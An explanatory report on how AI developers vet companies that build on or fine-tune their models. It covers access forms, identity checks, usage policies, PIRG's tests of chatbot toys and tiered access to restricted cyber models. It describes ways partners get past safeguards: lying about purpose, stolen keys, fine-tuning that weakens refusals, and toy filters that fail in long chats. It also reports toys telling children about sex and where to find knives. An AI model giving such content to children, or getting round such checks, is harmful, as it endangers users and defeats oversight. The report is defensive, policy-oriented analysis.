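# How AI developers vet the companies that modify and build on their models

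## What does a partner receive, and what can go wrong?

Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, sell other companies the right to build on those models. A bank may use a model in its customer-service chat, a drug company may train one further on its laboratory data, and a phone maker may run one on its handsets. Developers vet these companies to decide which to trust and how much to give them. They check a company's identity, ownership, purpose and competence before granting access, and check again while the company has it. This resembles the "know your customer" duty in banking, which requires a bank to establish who a client is and why the client wants an account.

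A partner is a company that builds on a developer's model, whether or not it changes the model. A sub-customer is a person or company that reaches the model through a partner and has no contract with the developer. The academic literature often uses a narrower category than "partner". *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) covers "downstream developers", who modify someone else's model, and leaves out companies that use a model unchanged. Both groups matter for vetting, because an unchanged model in a carelessly built product can also do harm.

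According to Williams and colleagues, partners who modify a model can raise its risks by making it more capable or by weakening the developer's safety features. Either can happen by accident. For example, a company that improves a model's chemistry for commercial reasons also makes it more useful to someone who wants to poison people.

### Five forms of access

What a partner can do depends mostly on where the model's weights are. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model without asking permission, and can train it further.

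A partner that builds a wrapper does not receive the model itself. Its product sends users' requests to an unaltered model through the developer's interface and shows them the replies. Snapchat's chatbot My AI used OpenAI's technology this way when the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reviewed such arrangements in *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024). Users could report a bad answer in the app only to Snapchat, and OpenAI did not require its partners to forward such reports. A developer could therefore process all of a product's conversations without learning of users' complaints about them.

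Hosted fine-tuning lets the partner change the model by training it further on the partner's own data, while the weights stay on the machines of the developer or a cloud provider. Amazon's Nova Forge lets customers start earlier than ordinary fine-tuning does. A customer can begin from a checkpoint, a saved state of one of Amazon's Nova models from partway through its training, according to *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The customer can then mix its own data with Amazon's and reward the model for doing well in its own simulations. The travel site Booking.com and the drug company Nimbus Therapeutics were among the first customers, according to Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025).

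Customers must request access to Amazon's Nova Forge and wait for the Nova team to approve it, according to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*. Customers who want to loosen the content rules on certain Nova models must talk to an account manager separately. Those with an approved business need can adjust settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, but AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) lists controls that nobody can switch off, including those that protect children and privacy.

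Amazon built Nova and runs the machines that host Nova Forge models, so it could in principle read everything that passes through them. Amazon gives up much of that access in its contract. AWS's service terms, as of May 2026, promise the customer exclusive use of its customised model and bar Amazon from accessing it except to run the service or obey the law. Automated classifiers (programs that sort text by type of harm) may scan requests and replies, but no employee reads them and the hosting service does not store them, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. If the classifiers detect a likely violation, AWS may ask the customer about its use, and may suspend a customer who does not answer or will not comply.

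Resale through a cloud provider puts another company between developer and partner. The developer hands over less of the model than in fine-tuning, but sees less of the customers. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running other companies' models. The customer accepts AWS's terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* adds that the customer also accepts any licence terms set by the model's seller. In its advice to public bodies, AWS leaves the customer to confirm that the model's developer permits the intended use. The developer can waive some restrictions on application, but others are absolute.

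Anthropic's access to customer data on Bedrock changed within months. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, customers had to agree to send their prompts and the replies to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and have people review some of them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that this data had stayed inside AWS for every earlier model on Bedrock. By November the policy had changed, and AWS's *Data retention* now states that AWS itself keeps the text of Fable conversations for up to 30 days and may review it, and that Anthropic does not receive it. AWS may still give developers information about how customers use their models, as long as it leaves out the content. Anthropic's access also depends on which AWS product a customer uses. Those who buy Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, rather than Bedrock, agree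 that Anthropic will process everything.

Withdrawing a model through a cloud provider works, but it is a blunt measure. On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic cited a US export control directive and asked AWS to cut off Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for all users. AWS complied. Fable 5 has since returned to Bedrock.

Licensing the weights gives a partner more, because it gets a copy of the model to run, and sometimes alter, on its own machines. Google's deal with Apple is the most prominent arrangement near this end of the scale, though it is not a clear example. In January 2026, the two companies announced in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In June, Apple described the result as five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on Apple's devices and three on its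 private servers, the most capable of them on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud.

Apple's executives then played down Google's contribution. They told reporters that Apple used none of the models Google deploys to its own customers, and that it had refined four of its five models on the outputs of Gemini models, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. They said only that the fifth model's quality was similar to Gemini's. It is not public whether Google handed over any weights; *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, a news report on the deal, noted that the companies disclosed neither the financial nor the technical terms.

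Either way, vetting works much the same in practice. Apple runs models derived from Gemini where Google cannot monitor them. Even in Google's own data centres, Apple required a set-up in which the chips could not expose what its servers were processing. Apple also does its own safety training and has native speakers of the supported languages probe the models for failures. Google could presumably stop supplying new versions, but it has no evident way to access a model already on somebody's phone.

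Openly downloadable weights are the widest form of access. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for instance, without applying to OpenAI, so there is no partner to vet. A cloud provider that hosts such a model can still monitor its own customers, but has less reason to. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for storing suspicious traffic to OpenAI's other models for up to 30 days but exempts the gpt-oss models. Storing gpt-oss traffic would achieve little, since a customer who objected could run the same model elsewhere.

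At most, a developer keeps the following powers under each form. Contracts often leave it with less.

| Form of access | See | Test | Change | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Requests and replies, but not who the user is | The model at any time; the finished product only as an outside user would | The model and its filters, for all partners at once | Immediately, by closing the account |
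| Hosted fine-tuning | Training data and traffic, where the contract allows | The altered model, before and after release, where the contract allows | Filters around the model; the base model for future versions | Immediately, by ceasing to run the altered model |
| Resale through a cloud provider | Whatever the cloud provider passes on | Its own model, but on Bedrock not a customer's fine-tuned version | New versions and conditions of use, through the cloud provider | Quickly, if the cloud provider acts on the request |
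| Licensed weights | What the partner reports under the contract | Versions the partner submits | Later versions only | In law, by ending the licence; the copy stays until the partner deletes it |
| Openly downloadable weights | Only what users publish | The model before release; altered copies that others publish | Later releases only | Nothing that anyone has already downloaded |

A developer loses the most control when it goes from letting partners resell its model to licensing them the weights. Until then, it can correct the mistake if it has misjudged a partner, but afterwards it has to rely on the judgement it made beforehand. Williams and colleagues also expect modification to be riskier once others have the weights.

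### One request along the chain

Suppose a company sells a homework tutor to schools and runs it on Claude through Bedrock. A pupil asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed.

The school knows who the pupil is. The tutoring company, which is the partner, may know the pupil only by a login number, but it knows what the product is for. It adds instructions to the pupil's question, telling the model that it is teaching chemistry to a fourteen-year-old. AWS receives the combined text under the tutoring company's account. It knows who pays the bill and may keep text sent to the newest Claude models, but it has no dealings with the school or the pupil. Anthropic, which trained the model and wrote the rules for its use, receives neither the text nor the pupil's name.

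| Party | Knows the user? | Knows the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| School (sub-customer) | Yes | Yes, as far as a teacher can tell |
| Tutoring company (partner) | By login, perhaps not by name | The product's purpose, but not what each pupil wants |
| AWS (cloud provider) | No | Only as the text suggests it |
| Anthropic (developer) | No | Only what the customer has declared, if anything |

If the company bought access from Anthropic directly, Anthropic would have the text and the company's account details but still would not know who the pupil is. The text would also prove little, because the line about a fourteen-year-old chemistry student is the partner's own claim, and someone who wanted the gas for worse reasons could write the same line.

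The contracts deal with this by making each company responsible for the next one in the chain. AWS holds its customer responsible for what the customer's own users type, and when its systems detect a likely violation, it emails questions to the address on the account. In the example, the questions would go to the tutoring company, which would have to ask the school, which would have to find the pupil. A developer vetting a partner is therefore also judging whether the partner knows its own users well enough to answer such questions, because nobody further up the chain can.

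### Three ways a partner can fail

Partners can fail in different ways, and a check that catches one kind of failure may be useless against another. For example, a developer's record of removing fake accounts is very weak evidence of how well it spots carelessly made products.

A partner may lie about its purpose. A firm that claims to be building a writing aid may be producing scam messages, or collecting the model's replies to train a rival model. An identity check confirms that the company exists and that the applicant acts for it, which stops invented firms and people using false names. An ownership check establishes who controls the company, and can expose a real business acting for someone the developer has barred. Neither check catches a genuine, openly owned firm that lies about its intended use. To catch that, the developer has to check whether the stated use fits the company's business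 and, later, whether the traffic fits the stated use.

Purpose is the hardest of these to establish, because permitted and forbidden uses can look alike from outside. Apple refined its models on Gemini's outputs as part of a deal with Google. AWS's terms forbid customers to generate content for the express purpose of training a model unless the service allows it. The requests in the two cases might be hard to tell apart, and the difference is that Google had agreed to Apple's use. When a company applies for access, the developer has little to go on beyond the applicant's own account, so most checking of purpose has to happen after access begins. If the partner has licensed the model's weights, the developer may have no traffic to check.

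An honest partner can still build poor safeguards. For example, the toymaker FoloToy's AI teddy bear gave testers answers unfit for children. Such a company would pass checks on its identity and ownership, and its stated purpose is true. The developer might catch the problem only by checking the company's competence, including whether it has filters suited to its users, has tested the product, and reads complaints. An acceptance test, which the product must pass before release, is better still. Such checks matter more when the partner trains the model further, since that can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. Williams and colleagues point out that the company making the change may know too little about the underlying model to see the danger, while the original developer cannot foresee every change.

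The third failure is stolen or resold access. A program identifies itself to a developer's interface with a key, a long secret string, and anyone who has the key can use the account. If a thief takes the key from a hospital's software supplier, the developer has correctly verified the supplier's identity, but the thief can use the account without being checked. A security check covers how the partner stores its keys, which employees can reach them, and how fast it would notice a surge in use. Monitoring by the developer can also help, because a thief's requests are unlikely to resemble the supplier's.

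Resale is a security problem when an employee sells a key on the side. When a company quietly resells its access as a business, it has lied about its purpose, and the signs are those of the first failure, such as far more traffic than its stated product could need. In either case, the developer can cancel the key once it finds out. If someone steals a licensed copy of the weights, there is no key to cancel, so the developer has to check the security of a partner that will hold weights before delivery, and much more strictly than it checks a company that only sends requests.

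## What do AI developers check before ordinary commercial access?

From 2020 to 2022, OpenAI examined each product that other companies built on its models before it could launch. Now a company can usually get ordinary access, meaning access to the models on general sale, with little more than an email address and a payment card. Developers still publish rules about what partners may build, and some check identity documents, but they mostly look for misuse after a company has started using the models. Trusted access, which gives verified applicants capabilities withheld from ordinary customers, involves much closer checks.

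### OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications

In June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3, its large language model at the time, to outside companies through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. Partners could experiment once OpenAI had admitted them, but they needed a second approval before going live. According to OpenAI's announcement of the API, as updated that September, its reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported this kind of use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the partner would deal with misuse, and who the end users were.

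OpenAI gave heavy weight to how open-ended a product was, because it thought a product was easiest to misuse if it let people generate large amounts of any text they liked with little effort. A partner could improve its chances of approval by having a person check the output, restricting who could use the product, filtering replies, capping their length or limiting the product to a few topics.

Applicants answered these questions on a form, the OpenAI Pre-Launch Review Request. They described the product in no more than five lines, said who would use it, gave the maximum length of inputs and outputs, and listed their safeguards. They also sent a video of the product at work, up to two minutes for each feature. The video had to show how the product responded to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically replied within two working days with an approval, a refusal or a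 request for more information.

The video was a crude test, since the applicant chose the awkward input and could rehearse it. It still gave OpenAI some evidence of competence, because an applicant that had never considered bad inputs would have had to think of one. The form checked identity less well, since an applicant with no company, website or LinkedIn profile could say so and continue with the application.

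OpenAI sorted uses into three groups. *Structured access* (2022), a paper on controlled ways of releasing AI models, gives an example of each: extracting keywords from a passage was generally safe, generating spam was forbidden, and writing social media posts was decided case by case. A favourable rating did not guarantee approval. *Exploring GPT-3*, a 2021 Packt handbook, shows how to build an app that answers questions only from a file the app's owner supplies. Under OpenAI's guidelines, such an app was "almost-always approvable", but OpenAI still decided on each one.

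Chatbots faced the strictest rules. In *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a programmer asked about a voice chatbot that children might use. The guidelines quoted in the thread banned flirtatious and sexual chatbots. They allowed friendship bots with open-ended topics only if the partner building them met a very high standard, such as showing that it could reliably keep the conversation to named subjects. A stricter reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, said that open-ended chatbots were a disallowed use and recommended output filters and age-appropriate content for an audience of children.

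In the thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples*, an OpenAI staff member wrote that the company tried to give rejected applicants feedback so they could change their products to meet its safety policies. Some partners still found the review process arbitrary. One complained in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* that OpenAI's rules had disqualified the partner's application halfway through development.

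### Why OpenAI ended the review

By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and tens of thousands of programmers were building on OpenAI's platform, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI dropped the waiting list for the API that November but still reviewed applications before they went live (OpenAI, 2021). It ended this review in the autumn of 2022, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025). From October 25 partners no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application, and from November 9 they no longer had to register applications.

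The following March, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* listed the end of the review among several changes the company had made after customer feedback, and said better automated monitoring had made it possible. According to *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a news report from the same month, OpenAI also said it had approved the overwhelming majority of apps. The review may have caught little, or the published guidelines may have deterred applicants whom OpenAI would have refused.

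OpenAI's experience with misuse gives better support for the change. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Many were doing things the company had not expected, or had not expected to be common, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI's early rules had focused on disinformation, so it had capped the length of outputs, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. Monitoring may reveal risks that a company did not think to ask about on a form.

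But monitoring is a poor substitute for advance review when the danger is a carelessly designed product, because the traffic may reveal weak safeguards only after someone has been harmed. Reviewing the partner's plans can reveal them before anyone uses the product. OpenAI still approves some products in advance, though it doesn't require approval for a toy that uses its API. Under its *App submission guidelines*, partners submit plugins for approval, and OpenAI may remove an approved plugin that later breaks its rules.

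### Identity checks and use-case forms

In April 2025 OpenAI brought back a check before access, but of a different kind. Partners must complete organisation verification before they can use some of its more advanced models. Someone at the organisation submits a government-issued identity document, which can verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of customers deliberately broke its usage policies.

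OpenAI's verification now establishes who someone is, which makes it harder for a banned partner to return under a new name, although a colleague's identity document might be enough to get around it. It does not establish who controls the company or what product they are building. In 2020, OpenAI questioned applicants closely about their products and accepted people who had no company.

Anthropic asks customers about their purpose when they sign up, and in 2026 it began to ask some users for identity documents as well. Customers who use its models through Amazon Bedrock fill in a separate form the first time, giving their company's name, website and industry and describing the intended users and use. When AWS simplified the process in 2025, it granted access as soon as the customer submitted the form, without requiring anyone to review the answers first. The form is still useful as a record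 to compare with the customer's later traffic.

Microsoft now requires applications mainly for riskier requests. When it made OpenAI's models generally available on its Azure cloud service in 2023, every customer had to apply and describe their intended use. It has since dropped that requirement for most models, but customers must still apply and be approved for what it calls limited access if they want to weaken the content filters or switch off human review of suspected abuse. Amazon has a similar process for its Nova models. Staff at both companies review customers who ask for fewer safeguards, but this process doesn't identify careless partners that keep the default settings.

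### Usage policies as a screen

For most partners, then, the main barrier to building a forbidden product is the developer's usage policy. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bans some uses outright, including weapons development, spam and election interference. It allows others on conditions. A partner may offer tailored legal or medical advice only with a licensed professional appropriately involved, and may not automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing, employment or credit without human review. The policy requires OpenAI's advance approval for one category, national security and intelligence work.

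Under these conditions, the partner does much of the work of the old review. In 2021 a company building a medical chatbot had to explain its safeguards to OpenAI. Now it has to read the policy, recognise that the condition applies and decide for itself what "appropriate involvement" means. The policy has also become less specific to partners. In June 2022 OpenAI had separate requirements for each category of application. Since October 2025 a single set of rules has covered all its products, so the same text applies to a toymaker and to someone using ChatGPT at home.

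A usage policy can therefore screen out only applicants who read it and intend to comply. It is more useful after access is granted, because it gives the developer grounds for closing an account.

Developers have very different rules on children. Google's are the strictest, barring partners from using its models in any service directed at people under 18 or likely to be accessed by them, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten version of an NBC News report from March 2026. Anthropic allows products for minors if the partner adds safeguards suited to their age and tells users that the product runs on AI. OpenAI also allows them but forbids partners from exposing minors to graphic or sexual content. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bans children under 13 from its own chatbot, but its terms for business customers contain no such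 ban.

### PIRG's sign-up test

In March 2026, R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich of the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, reported on how developers apply these rules at sign-up. Their testers applied for access to models from five companies. Landymore writes in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic details such as an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

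The testers then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear for children on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News Clone reported that the three were Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

| Developer | Minimum age for its own chatbot | May partners build for children? | Did it ask PIRG about children? | Did PIRG build the bear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Yes, with conditions | No | Yes |
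| Google | 13 | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | 18 | Yes, with conditions | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | 13 | No age limit in its business terms | No | Not reported |

Google bans this use outright but did not ask applicants about it at sign-up, though a single question would have alerted an honest applicant to the ban. Anthropic did ask, but the testers still built the bear. NBC's reporters also found that Anthropic showed its extra rules on products for minors only to customers who signed up as organisations, not to those who signed up as individuals.

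Even so, Anthropic's question has some value. Cross told Landymore that, if she ran an AI company, she would at least want a list of everyone who said they were making a product for children. With that list, a developer could send those partners its rules, test their products and check their traffic more often. A partner could stay off the list by lying, but a toymaker with poor filters often has no reason to lie.

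The test measured only what developers ask at the start. The simulated bear was a few minutes old, so monitoring had almost nothing to detect. In its reply to PIRG, OpenAI relied on what happens later. It said that its rules for protecting minors apply to everyone who uses its API, that it runs classifiers to detect harm to minors, and that it takes action against those who break the rules. A toy already in shops is a better test of that defence.

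### The Kumma bear

FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that ran on an OpenAI model. In November 2025 PIRG reported that the bear had told the group's testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light a match. It had also talked at length about sex, including fetishes such as teacher-student role-play.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy also halted sales of its AI toys. OpenAI acted on findings from PIRG, a consumer group that had bought one of the bears and talked to it. Until then, the monitoring that had replaced the pre-launch review had not taken the bear off the market.

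FoloToy put its toys back on sale after the halt. By March 2026 it was advertising access to GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model than the one that had caused the trouble. When PIRG asked, OpenAI said that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy might have lied about its model, opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's openly downloadable models. GPT-5.1 is not openly downloadable, so in the last case the advertisement would still have been wrong. OpenAI did not say which explanation was right, and the public evidence doesn't show whether FoloToy regained access.

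OpenAI may not always know which companies use its models either. Alilo, another toymaker, sells a plastic rabbit for children as young as three and said it used an OpenAI model. OpenAI replied that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a December 2025 news report. If Alilo's claim was true, it probably got the model through another company, and OpenAI could have vetted all its own partners without learning about Alilo.

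Toymakers' claims are not much help in tracing which models toys use. PIRG found more than 20 toys on sale that were advertised as using OpenAI's models and five advertised as using Google's, which would break Google's terms. Some sellers misspelt the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' models in the same toy.

PIRG tested toys again for its November 2026 report. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Alilo's rabbit failed for the second year running. It gave sexually explicit advice and told testers where they might find bleach, knives and plastic bags. A year earlier, Alilo had said it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". The filters on the rabbit and on a toy panda made by GoLabs became less reliable as conversations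 went on. A short demonstration, like the two-minute videos that OpenAI used to collect, could easily have missed this problem.

### Is child safety the toymaker's job?

OpenAI has said that the companies making toys with its models are responsible for keeping minors safe. Anthropic likewise requires partners to supply the safeguards. There is a good case for this, because the toymaker decides who the toy is for, writes the character's instructions and can add filters. It can also hear from parents when something goes wrong, whereas the developer receives text from a user whose age it does not know. Kumma's improvement suggests that a toymaker can keep minors safe, whichever model the bear now uses.

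However, FoloToy improved its toy only after PIRG had publicly criticized it and OpenAI had suspended it. Alilo, which OpenAI said it did not directly control, promised a review but then produced another unsafe rabbit. Making the partner responsible works only if someone notices when the partner fails, and in both cases PIRG noticed. The partner may also be a small company that is adapting a model designed for adults and cannot retrain it. "Some AI companies say their chatbots aren't for kids," Cross told Daily Voice, but they leave "unvetted third parties" to make the toys safe.

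Developers can do more than their reply implies. A toymaker usually has to tell the model what role to play, so a developer that can read the requests could search them for instructions to act as a child's toy. It could then ask the company for a sample toy and hold a long conversation with the toy, as PIRG did. Reviewing every application on a platform with millions of users would take a large staff, but there are far fewer AI toys to check. Campaigners who searched Amazon's American site in November 2026 found only a little over 50. PIRG tested seven for its annual report, and a company with OpenAI's resources could test all of them, at least where it can trace the maker.

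Retailers have begun to do some of this checking instead. On November 23, 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children. By December 3, Amazon had removed toys from Alilo, GoLabs and at least six other brands, according to the campaign group Fairplay (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Amazon said that brands must get its approval before selling AI toys and meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay replied that Amazon had missed a few toys and that it was unclear how it would decide which brands to approve. Children who already own an unsafe toy can keep talking to it until the toymaker or the model's developer cuts it off.

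## What do they check before access to restricted models?

Some AI models can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks better than all but the most skilled human experts. Both criminals and people who defend computer networks want those skills, so OpenAI and Anthropic offer them only to applicants who pass closer checks than ordinary customers do.

The restricted version is sometimes the same model as the public one. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and, on the same day, Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A security team that works on software flaws is likely to run into such filters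 often, and vetting lets the developer relax them for that team without relaxing them for everyone.

### Applying to OpenAI's programme

Organisations seeking access to OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, start by filling in a form. In August 2026, the Ukrainian version, *Подати запит на довірений доступ для кібербезпеки*, had four parts, covering the organisation's identity, its contact person, its dealings with OpenAI and how it planned to use the programme. By late November, OpenAI had renamed the form *Request Daybreak Access*, and its first question was whether the applicant was a government body or working for one.

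The person who submits the form certifies that the answers are accurate and complete, as far as they can tell after proper checks. They also certify that they have authority to sign for the organisation, that it accepts the programme's terms, and that they will tell OpenAI promptly in writing if any answer turns out to be wrong or out of date. They then show a government-issued identity document and give basic information about the company.

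According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* guide, the identity verification company Persona next emails the contact person to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the equivalent of KYC for companies. OpenAI then checks for itself whether the applicant is eligible and suitable, and decides which tier of access to grant. The guide doesn't mention an ownership check.

OpenAI may also ask about the applicant's cybersecurity capabilities and the defensive work it wants to do. It considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion allows OpenAI to favour applicants who would do the most good with the model, which has little to do with whether they are safe. A large security firm can meet this criterion more easily than a small one. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

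Unlike OpenAI's ordinary organisation verification, this process covers the applicant's purpose, though OpenAI still relies mainly on the applicant's own account of it. OpenAI says on the form that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards.

### What each tier unlocks

OpenAI offers two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and requires a further approval for its newest cyber model.

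| Level | Who may apply | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on the newest general models, for authorised attack testing and research |
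| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | OpenAI's newest cyber model |

OpenAI screens requests with filters outside the model and trains the model itself to decline some of them. Blue removes the filters, but the model still declines the riskiest requests. Red adds a model trained to decline far fewer requests.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test that used advanced requests of the kind an attacker might make. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red, completed 95.0%. A dishonest applicant who got into Blue would therefore get little help with the most dangerous tasks, though Blue also supports finding vulnerabilities, which attackers want to do too. Mistakenly approving an applicant for Red would do much more harm.

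OpenAI has since raised the tier customers need to get looser safeguards on its stronger general models. In August, the Blue tier was enough for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the end of November, customers needed the Red tier to get looser safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Higher tiers also have stricter security conditions. Individuals, who can normally apply only for Blue, need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to sign in. In May, organisations could simply attest that their staff used a phishing-resistant sign-in method, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Red customers must now enforce single sign-on, which lets a company control all its employees' logins in one place. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI verifies the customer's security set-up before access begins. By default, it accepts API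 requests only from network addresses the customer has registered.

### Customers whose data OpenAI does not keep

Under an arrangement called zero data retention, OpenAI discards some business customers' data immediately after processing it. A bank might want this for confidential code, but OpenAI then has no record to examine if it later suspects that someone used the bank's account for an attack.

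When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier restricted model, it warned that more permissive models might come with extra limits for these customers. The limits might also apply on some third-party platforms, where OpenAI sees less of the user and the request, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a Locked-Down AI Model for Cyber Defense*. Customers approved for Daybreak must still request zero data retention separately.

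In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes it as a way to watch for risky activity while still supporting zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store customers' data. OpenAI generally requires it for customers with zero data retention who use GPT-6 Cyber, its most sensitive model, through the API.

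Customers can also access Daybreak models through Amazon Bedrock, but they must enrol in Daybreak first (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). OpenAI therefore decides who gets access, even though customers use the models in their own AWS environments. For Red customers on Bedrock, OpenAI's help page lists GPT-5.6-Cyber but not GPT-6 Cyber.

### Who pays for misuse?

Under OpenAI's contract, giving misleading information in an application or failing to report a change is a material breach, and OpenAI may suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund.

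The customer must also indemnify OpenAI, covering its damages and legal costs if a third party makes a claim against it because the customer's access was used in breach of the terms. The limits on liability in OpenAI's ordinary services agreement don't apply to these terms, so a customer could owe far more than it paid for the model. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to accept such a clause.

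The indemnity covers any forbidden use of the approved accounts and keys, so a customer may have to pay even when a thief used its key. That gives an established company a strong reason to guard its access and choose carefully which employees get it. The indemnity does little to deter a criminal who has set up a company with no assets.

### No access for the customer's customers

An approved company may not pass its Daybreak access on to its own customers. OpenAI prohibits "resale, proxying, embedding, or downstream access" for outsiders, and its onboarding guide also excludes security services that a company sells to others.

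Suppose a software company sells hospitals a program that checks their computer systems for flaws. With ordinary access, the company can build the program on one of OpenAI's general models, with the usual safeguards. If OpenAI approves the company for Blue, its engineers can use the same model with fewer refusals to check the company's own code. They can't build that version into the program, even if every hospital would pass OpenAI's checks.

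Under its strictest vetting, OpenAI forbids most integration and doesn't try to screen sub-customers. This is reasonable because a developer can learn little about them. If only the approved company's own staff may use the model, OpenAI has just one organisation to judge and hold responsible. However, these rules offer little to developers looking for a way to vet sub-customers.

OpenAI enforces the ban partly through its software. Reduced refusals are off until an administrator turns them on for particular employees or projects. In June, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a company had to reserve a whole account or workspace for internal security work. OpenAI now also allows an internal-only project within an account that serves outside customers. This is more convenient, but it puts the restricted model closer to customers' traffic. A company that quietly sent its customers'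 requests through the internal project would break the rules, and OpenAI would have to detect this from the traffic.

### The exception for security vendors

One important exception is OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, launched on June 22, 2026, which lets selected security companies use its restricted models in what they sell. Until then, approved organisations had mainly used the models on systems they owned or had permission to test, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI's terms leave room for such an exception, since they forbid customers to share or sell access unless OpenAI has agreed in writing beforehand.

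At launch, vendors could build on GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) specified that direct access to the model would stay with the vendors. In August, OpenAI opened Blue and Red to vendors. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 of them, including Accenture, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare.

Vendors can take part in two ways. In a managed service, the vendor's trained staff run the model and give the client the results. In a product integration, the vendor builds the model into a product that does a limited set of tasks and returns selected outputs. In both cases, a hospital might get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but it couldn't query the model directly.

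A vendor applies to the programme through a form, and if its plans are "a good fit", OpenAI contacts it to discuss them. The two companies then build and test the product together, including its safeguards, before the vendor launches it. This process resembles the product review that OpenAI ran in GPT-3's early days more than anything it now requires of ordinary partners. In 2020 OpenAI published the questions its reviewers asked, but the programme's public page gives no criterion more specific than "a good fit".

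Sub-customers are still a problem under the exception, because a client could ask a vendor to test someone else's system. The vendor has to establish that the client owns the system or has permission to test it. OpenAI says safeguards "can include" identity verification, agreed limits on what the vendor tests, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work. It doesn't specify whose identity the vendor must verify or which clients it must refuse. A managed service seems safer than an integrated product, since an employee can question a suspicious request before running it.

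OpenAI's separate terms for government work are narrower. Contractors and security vendors may use their access only to support the approved work and may not embed it in products.

### Whom does Anthropic choose?

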